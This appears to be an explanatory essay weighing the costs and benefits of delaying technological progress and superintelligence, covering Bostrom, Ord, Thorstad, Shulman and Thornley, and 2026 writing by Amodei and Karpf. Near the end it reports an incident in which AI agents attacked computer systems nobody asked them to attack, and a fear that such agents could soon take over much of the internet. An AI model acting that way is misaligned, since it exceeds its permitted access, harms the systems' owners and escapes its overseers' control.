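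Bostrom's larger estimate counts simulated minds instead of biological people. Computers around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10^17, so the computers around each star could run 10^25 minds. Each second of delay then loses about 10^29 lives.

These numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress, but extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only its first years. Let p be the chance that humanity survives to settle space, and L the number of years it could then last. A delay of d years that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point leaves the expected total unchanged if

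(p + 0.01) × (L − d) = p × L, so d = 0.01 × L / (p + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a small increase in humanity's chance of survival can justify a long delay in progress. If the future could last 1 billion years and the chance of survival is 99%, raising that chance by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. If the chance is 50%, the same increase would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years. Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict.

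A delay has to improve safety by more than the risk it adds. If natural disasters had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, waiting 10,000 years would add about one percentage point of risk, enough to cancel a one-point gain in safety. The delay also has to end. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so suppressing progress in a way that nobody could ever reverse might itself be an existential catastrophe.

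The same paper considers person-affecting views, on which extinction is bad only because it makes actual people's lives worse. Calculations based on these views exclude most future people, because a policy that changes the future also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born and none of them is made better or worse off. If humanity went extinct, each of the six billion people alive when the paper was written would lose about 40 years of life. On these views, Bostrom considers preventing extinction very important but not overriding, and compares it to fighting poverty and disease.

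Speed matters more if some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy far more advanced technology. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. People who hold a person-affecting view would then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### If progress also brings the end closer

Bostrom's argument assumes that the future ends at a fixed time, for example when the stars burn out. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research group Forethought. He plots the quality of life over time as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the future, as he explains in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If all progress came a year earlier, the curve would shift one year to the left. The table uses invented numbers for a future of five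 years.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year earlier | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 50 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year means people skip a year at today's quality and gain one at the best quality so far. If the advance also brings the end forward by a year, for example because scientists inevitably discover a technology that destroys humanity, people lose a year and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

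The end could also move by only part of a year. If it moves by a fraction f, the change in total value is

(1 − f) × quality in the extra final year − quality in the first year

Faster progress is good overall if f is less than 1 minus the ratio of first-year to final-year quality. In the table, that limit is one third. If life in the final year is ten times as good as life today, the limit is 90%. The same formula works if f is the probability that humanity's end depends on progress. Ord's argument is therefore strongest if life will never be much better than it is now.

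Ord does not claim that faster progress is bad, and he describes several cases in which the problem disappears. One is when an external cause, such as an asteroid impact or the death of the Sun, ends humanity. Progress could also lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, although Ord notes that natural extinction risk is already low. Speeding up only the safer kinds of progress could also help, but if faster progress is bad overall, the other kinds must be even worse than average.

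The argument also doesn't show that stagnation is better than progress. If humanity's end depends on progress, a one-year pause in everything gives humanity an extra year at today's quality of life, but a permanent halt also gives up all later improvement. Some of the growth models in the previous section add another exception, because faster growth lowers the total risk if richer societies spend enough on safety.

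### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the choice facing people who are already alive. He assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would let doctors cure diseases and reverse aging, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

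In the simplest version, people launch now or never. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that death rate, people would live for another 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

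(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97.1%

The limit is much lower under other assumptions. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Discounting also lowers the limit substantially, because it removes most of the value of later centuries. At 3% a year, 40 expected years count as 18.2 and 1,400 count as only 32.6.

Extra years may also lose value as life gets longer. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, so doubling a lifespan adds 67% to its value. The table applies these assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching.

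| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with later years worth less to the person | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% and twice as good as life today | 72% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, discounted at 3% | 15% |

The acceptable risk also varies widely around the average, depending on age. At a discount rate of 3%, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 76% in exchange for the 1,400 years, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 34%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

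### Why most of the best delays are short

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and s measures safety progress. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is −log(0.9), or 0.105, and the launch should happen once the risk falls to 18.6%.

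| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years comes from Bostrom's formula. His own table gives 14.3, apparently by mistake.

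When safety work is slow, a year of waiting usually removes too little risk to make up for the people who die in the meantime. When it is fast, a few years remove most of the risk. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety work is fairly slow.

Discounting lengthens the wait because the centuries of extra life count for less. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, a 3% discount rate raises the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With only 1% progress a year, it raises the wait from zero to 29 years. In the 10% case, the wait falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to 8.4 years if extra years also have diminishing value.

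In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to test. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before launching.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, and it assumes someone controls the timing, which nobody does. A badly run pause could push research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Treatments for aging that did not need superintelligence would justify a longer wait before launching it. He thinks it might make sense to launch 50 years from now if people expected deaths from aging to fall by 90% within five years.

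### Consent, posterity and the promise of long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses their own surgery, but a few people could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban.

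In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies to critics that people can study the benefits and drawbacks of a choice without settling who should make it. His reply supports doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company acting on the result unilaterally. If developing a technology requires the consent of the people affected, so does suppressing it, because some people would then die of diseases that the technology might have cured.

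Another critic points out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is as bad as killing 97% of people for certain. Most people would refuse to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even though the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may be wrong for other reasons, and that choosing the survivors by lottery would leave them and the victims with very unequal lives. The comparison still shows that the model gives no weight to the difference between a terrible loss of life and extinction.

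Many people also care about what happens after their own deaths. Bostrom considers grandparents who would delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, and suggests that younger people who want to save their parents roughly balance them. This argument leaves out concern for people not yet born, who have no wishes today that could balance it.

People disagree about how strong the concern for future generations is. As evidence that it is weak, one commenter cites falling birth rates, weak climate policy and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. As evidence that it is strong, another cites plans for nuclear waste that cover hundreds of years. None of this shows how many years of their own lives people would give up to protect future generations.

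The promised 1,400 years of life could also go to only a few people. If 10% of people received the treatment and the rest gained nothing, average remaining life would be 176 years, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only 1% received it, the acceptable risk would be 25%. Other critics warn that superintelligence could leave most people alive but permanently under the control of whoever owns it, which might be worse than death.

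Bostrom agrees that 1,400 is somewhat arbitrary, but says his later models do not depend on it. At a 3% discount rate, even an endless life would raise the acceptable risk only from 44% to 45%. This answers critics who think the number is too low, but a much smaller gain would still matter. If people gain only 20 years, the acceptable risk falls to 15%.

### Giving some weight to future people

Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible ethical view, so it matters how much the answer changes when future people also count.

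A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worked through an example in which the risk at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. People who think only of themselves would do best to wait eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they gave up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

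The same model can include the value of humanity's survival directly. The table uses the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, and expresses the value of survival, beyond what present people gain for themselves, as extra years of life for each person now alive.

| Added value of humanity's survival | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% |
| 1,400 years per living person | 7 years | 9.5% |
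| 14,000 years | 28 years | 1.1% |
| 1.4 million years | 84 years | 0.003% |

Once survival is already valued highly, valuing it ten times as highly adds only about 28 years to the wait, because each further year of safety work removes less risk. Other dangers shorten the wait. If humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes until a successful launch ends that risk, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch after about 29 years. Concern for future people can therefore justify decades of delay, but in this model it justifies a permanent ban only if safety work stalls while launching is still very risky.

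People unsure which moral view is right could average the values that the views give to survival, weighting each by the probability that the view is correct. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the view in the last row, and otherwise counts only present people, would assign survival an expected value of 14,000 years and wait 28 years. A view she thinks is almost certainly wrong would then determine the policy. The method also assumes that value under different moral theories can be expressed in the same units.

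Bostrom suggests a "moral parliament" as another way to handle such uncertainty. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. A small group of longtermist delegates could not impose a delay of several decades, but they might negotiate a short pause between building a system and launching it. Such a pause would do little harm to present people and could remove much of the risk.

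### How much the future is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the expected future is large enough to support Bostrom's 2003 conclusion, because humanity gains less by surviving this century if later centuries are also dangerous. If each century has the same value v and the same risk R of extinction, preventing extinction this century preserves an expected future worth v / R. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × v / R. If R is 20%, that is 0.05v, or five years of present welfare.

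The expected future is therefore much larger only if the current "time of perils" ends. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, the same one-point reduction would be worth 10,000 years. Thorstad thinks longtermists need strong evidence for such a fall and have not provided it.

Thorstad's doubts also apply to superintelligence. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century after the launch, a life expectancy of 1,400 years would fall to about 340. With that life expectancy and an expected future for humanity of about 450 years, the best time to wait before launching in the earlier example is between seven and eight years. That is far less than the 28 or 84 years that a larger future would justify, but much longer than eight months.

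Discounting welfare similarly reduces the value of the future. The table shows the value of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point if population and welfare stay at today's levels.

| View of the future | Years of present welfare |
|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years and later welfare counts fully | 10 million |
| Risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one | 10,000 |
| Risk stays at 20% a century | 5 |
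| Welfare is discounted at 0.1% a year | 10 |
| Welfare is discounted at 1% a year | 1 |
| Only people now alive count, with 40 years each | 0.4 |

A commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* writes that many effective altruists use a discount rate of zero but accept that it should be slightly higher because humanity might not survive. Discounting for this reason treats a future person's welfare as uncertain but just as important as anyone else's. Thorstad's calculation already includes the risk of extinction, so discounting for it would count that risk twice.

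Pure time preference gives later welfare less weight even when that welfare is certain. Its defenders can argue that governments should respect voters' impatience, and that without some discounting, present people might have to make enormous sacrifices for many generations of descendants. But voters' impatience about their own lives does not show that they are entitled to discount other people's. A limit on how much anyone must sacrifice would also protect present people without giving later lives less weight.

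Ord finds it troubling to defend faster progress by appealing to impatience. If progress brings the end of humanity closer, people today gain at the expense of those who would have lived later, which he calls "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Even *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* concedes that the case for speed is much less clear without a social discount rate.

A higher discount rate can favour either speed or delay. It shortens the delay a total utilitarian would accept to prevent extinction, because most of the future they want to protect is far away. In Bostrom's 2026 model, it usually lengthens the delay, because the centuries of extra life from a successful launch are also far away, while a failed launch would kill people now.

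## Costing a regime that restricts technology

In an illustrative calculation, a regime that stops 2% of research for 50 years could benefit people now alive overall if it lowered the total risk of human extinction by less than one percentage point. One that stops half of all research would have to lower the risk by about 19 points, which is probably more than the total risk. Giving heavy weight to future generations makes both regimes much easier to justify, unless they might become permanent or tyrannical. If AI makes research much faster, each year of stopped research loses more value, but the risk may rise too.

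### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep such a discovery secret for long, and would find it almost impossible to remove all the world's metal.

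Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments gain far greater powers. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as 15% of humanity dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He rejects a general halt to research because he thinks it would lose so much value that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support giving up a few especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build and at best make nuclear energy slightly cheaper.

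Bostrom sees near-perfect policing and a world authority that can settle the most dangerous disputes between states as the way to provide general protection. He thinks most research could safely continue with both in place. Society would then mainly lose privacy and national independence rather than discoveries.

In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP, and he thinks it could pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. That price covers only running the system. He lists harms such as oppression and conformity but deliberately doesn't weigh them.

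Weak enforcement might achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% to 10%, because a few such people could be enough to destroy it. A regime against these weapons therefore has to be very strict, which also makes it more dangerous if the wrong people control it.

### A narrow regime and a broad one

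The following comparison is an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers. A narrow regime stops 2% of research and a broad one stops 50%, each for 50 years. The other assumptions are:

- Research adds 1% a year to incomes, and health gains worth another 0.5% of income.
- The loss is proportional to the share of research stopped.
- When the regime ends, the world catches up steadily over the next 50 years.
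- Losing 1% of income for a year is as bad as losing about two days of healthy life, as on Clancy's logarithmic scale.
- The catastrophe would kill everyone, and is equally likely in each of the 50 years.

Each year of the narrow regime then lowers later living standards by 0.03%, and each year of the broad one by 0.75%. By the end, people are about 1.5% worse off under the narrow regime and 31% under the broad one.

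Suppose that only people now alive count, and that each has 40 years left. Under the narrow regime their living standards are 0.6% lower on average, which over 40 years is equivalent to losing 0.12 years of life, or 44 days. If a catastrophe happened at a random time during the regime, they would each lose 16 years on average. The narrow regime breaks even if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe by 0.12 / 16, or 0.75 percentage points.

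The table shows the same calculation for a steady world population, first with a 3% discount rate, then with no discounting and a future worth 10,000 years of today's welfare.

| Who counts | Loss, narrow | Loss, broad | Cut in risk needed, narrow | Cut in risk needed, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0.12 years | 3.0 years | 0.75 points | 19 points |
| Everyone, discounted at 3% | 0.10 years | 2.5 years | 0.58 points | 15 points |
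| Everyone, with a future worth 10,000 years | 0.38 years | 9.4 years | 0.004 points | 0.09 points |

A regime could achieve these cuts only if there is enough risk to remove. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* combines Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% chance that a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people in the next century. At a constant rate, that is about 9% over 50 years. The broad regime would fall short in the first two rows even if it removed all of this risk, while the narrow one would need to remove at most about a twelfth of it.

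The share of research stopped and the value of the future have the largest effect on the required cut in risk. The broad regime needs 25 times the cut that the narrow one does, and the cut required in the last row is 1/200 of that in the first. The discount rate matters much less. For the broad regime, the required cut is 18 points at a discount rate of 7% and 7 points at 1%.

The last row depends on the assumption that the world catches up. If the lost progress is never recovered, the narrow regime needs a cut of about 0.75 points and the broad one about 19 points in all three rows. Each year of lost research then takes the same share of welfare from every later year, and extinction takes all of it, so giving more weight to later years raises both losses by the same proportion. Concern for future generations therefore favours a restrictive regime only if those generations can recover the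 lost progress.

### What passes an ordinary government test

Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more on catastrophe prevention is based on a ten-year American programme costing less than $400 billion. The programme includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.

They assume that the programme lowers the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the programme saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the programme passes the test even if only the benefits to them are counted.

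Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 points. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits of a cut that size are over 20 times the cost. The weak point is the size of the cut, which they support mainly by arguing that 0.1 points is a low bar.

The same method gives a rough cost for each regime if we assume a $30 trillion American economy, a regime that lasts only ten years, another ten years to catch up, and a 7% discount rate. The narrow regime would cost the United States about $475 billion, slightly more than the whole prevention programme. The broad one would cost about $12 trillion, roughly what Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures would justify spending to remove the entire risk for the decade, which they put at 1.85%.

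A government would probably start with the cheaper measures, leaving less risk for a regime to remove. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, either safer laboratories or pathogen monitoring alone cuts a 1% risk from engineered pathogens to 0.5%, but adding the second measure removes only another 0.25 percentage points. An analyst should therefore credit a regime only with the risk it removes after such measures are in place.

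Shulman and Thornley argue against basing government policy on the enormous value of the far future, because that reasoning would support extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. Their examples include paying researchers large salaries to do other things, and regulating technology so cautiously that people miss cures for diseases. They expect voters to reject such a policy, though opinions may change. In one survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

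### Mistakes, permanence and abuse

The basic comparison assumes that the regime stops only the research it targets, ends on time and works as planned. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the required reduction in risk, in percentage points.

| Change | Narrow, people now alive | Narrow, future worth 10,000 years | Broad, people now alive | Broad, future worth 10,000 years |
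|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.004 | 19 | 0.09 |
| Regulators also stop a tenth of safe research | 4.4 | 0.02 | – | – |
| 1% chance that the regime never ends | 0.75 | 0.02 | 19 | 0.59 |
| 50% chance that it prevents nothing | 1.5 | 0.008 | 38 | 0.19 |
| 1% chance of a lasting tyranny half as bad as extinction | 1.25 | 0.50 | 19 | 0.59 |
| Surveillance costs 1% of income | 2.0 | 0.006 | 20 | 0.10 |

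**Mistaken bans.** Suppose that 2% of research is dangerous, and that regulators catch 90% of it but also stop 10% of safe work. They would stop 11.6% of all research, and more than four fifths of the banned projects would be safe. Some of those projects might have produced defences against the same danger. Accurate screening is very valuable in a narrow regime, because if regulators stopped only 1% of safe work, the required cut would be about 1 point instead of 4.4.

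The third row assumes that a permanent regime destroys a share of the future's value equal to the share of research it stops. Permanence makes no difference to people with 40 years left to live, who would not see even a temporary regime end. But for someone who gives heavy weight to the future, a 1% chance of a permanent broad regime means an expected loss of 50 years of today's welfare, over five times the loss from the slower progress itself. A government that cannot lift a ban also gains nothing by learning that the danger was small.

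Bostrom warns that a world government could be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, there might be no other country left to show that something else works better. He also considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but notes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system ready for whoever takes power next to use. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce the danger.

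But Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much harsher one that frightened governments would otherwise build in a crisis. If so, the regime could lower the risk of tyranny, and the fifth row would have the wrong sign. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect, but for the narrow regime, a 1% chance of tyranny raises the required cut by more than a hundredfold when the future counts heavily.

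The last row shows that enforcement can cause a larger loss than stopping the research does. Universal surveillance costing 1% of income would mean a loss of 0.2 years of life for each person now alive, compared with 0.12 years from the research lost under the narrow regime. Licensing laboratories and screening DNA orders would presumably cost far less.

### A lost year when AI does research

All these figures assume that research continues at its historical pace. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, covering 372 results from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the results are full solutions, another 27% solve special cases, and 42% of the results have complete computer-checkable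 proofs. They very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

In one year, a ban on such systems could therefore prevent far more mathematical work than mathematicians do in that time. Other fields would gain less from the same speed because their research, unlike a proof, may need patients, factories or laboratory animals. Suppose that a medicine takes 12 years of laboratory work and seven years of human trials. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 19 years to 8.2, which is only about 2.3 times as fast.

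If AI tripled the overall pace of research, a year without research would lower living standards by 4.5% instead of 1.5%. Estimates based on past returns would then understate the loss by a factor of three. As in Davidson's example, the loss also depends on whether the regime delays the AI itself. If AI still arrived on schedule, missing a year of research at the old pace would leave the world only four months behind, because research would then move three times as fast.

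The danger may grow along with the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He also points to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

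The next table shows how faster research and higher risk offset each other. It counts only people now alive and starts from a yearly risk of 0.19%, equivalent to 17% a century.

| Pace of research | Yearly risk | Share of risk the narrow regime must remove | Share the broad regime must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.19% | 8% | more than all |
| Three times as fast | 0.19% | 24% | more than all |
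| Three times as fast | 0.56% | 8% | more than all |
| Three times as fast | 1.9% | 2.4% | 60% |

If research speeds up but the risk does not rise, both regimes become harder to justify. If the risk rises in the same proportion as the benefits, the case for each regime is unchanged. The broad regime can be justified only if the risk grows much more than the benefits.

Amodei wants to slow, but not stop, the improvement of AI models, and thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so a slowdown could lead to many deaths. About 62 million people die each year. If AI medicine would prevent half of those deaths and a slowdown delayed it by a full year, 31 million more people would die, or about 0.4% of the world's population. If the cures would have given each of them ten more years, and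 an average person would lose 40 years in an extinction, the slowdown would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points to save as many years of life as it loses. If the cures would have given them 40 years each, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 points. Both figures would be smaller if doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during the slowdown.

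In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. When he wrote, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. Rules that leading companies helped write could protect them from competitors while doing little for safety. If such rules delivered only half the promised cut in risk, the promised cut from a one-year slowdown would have to be 0.2 to 0.8 points to justify the same delay in cures.
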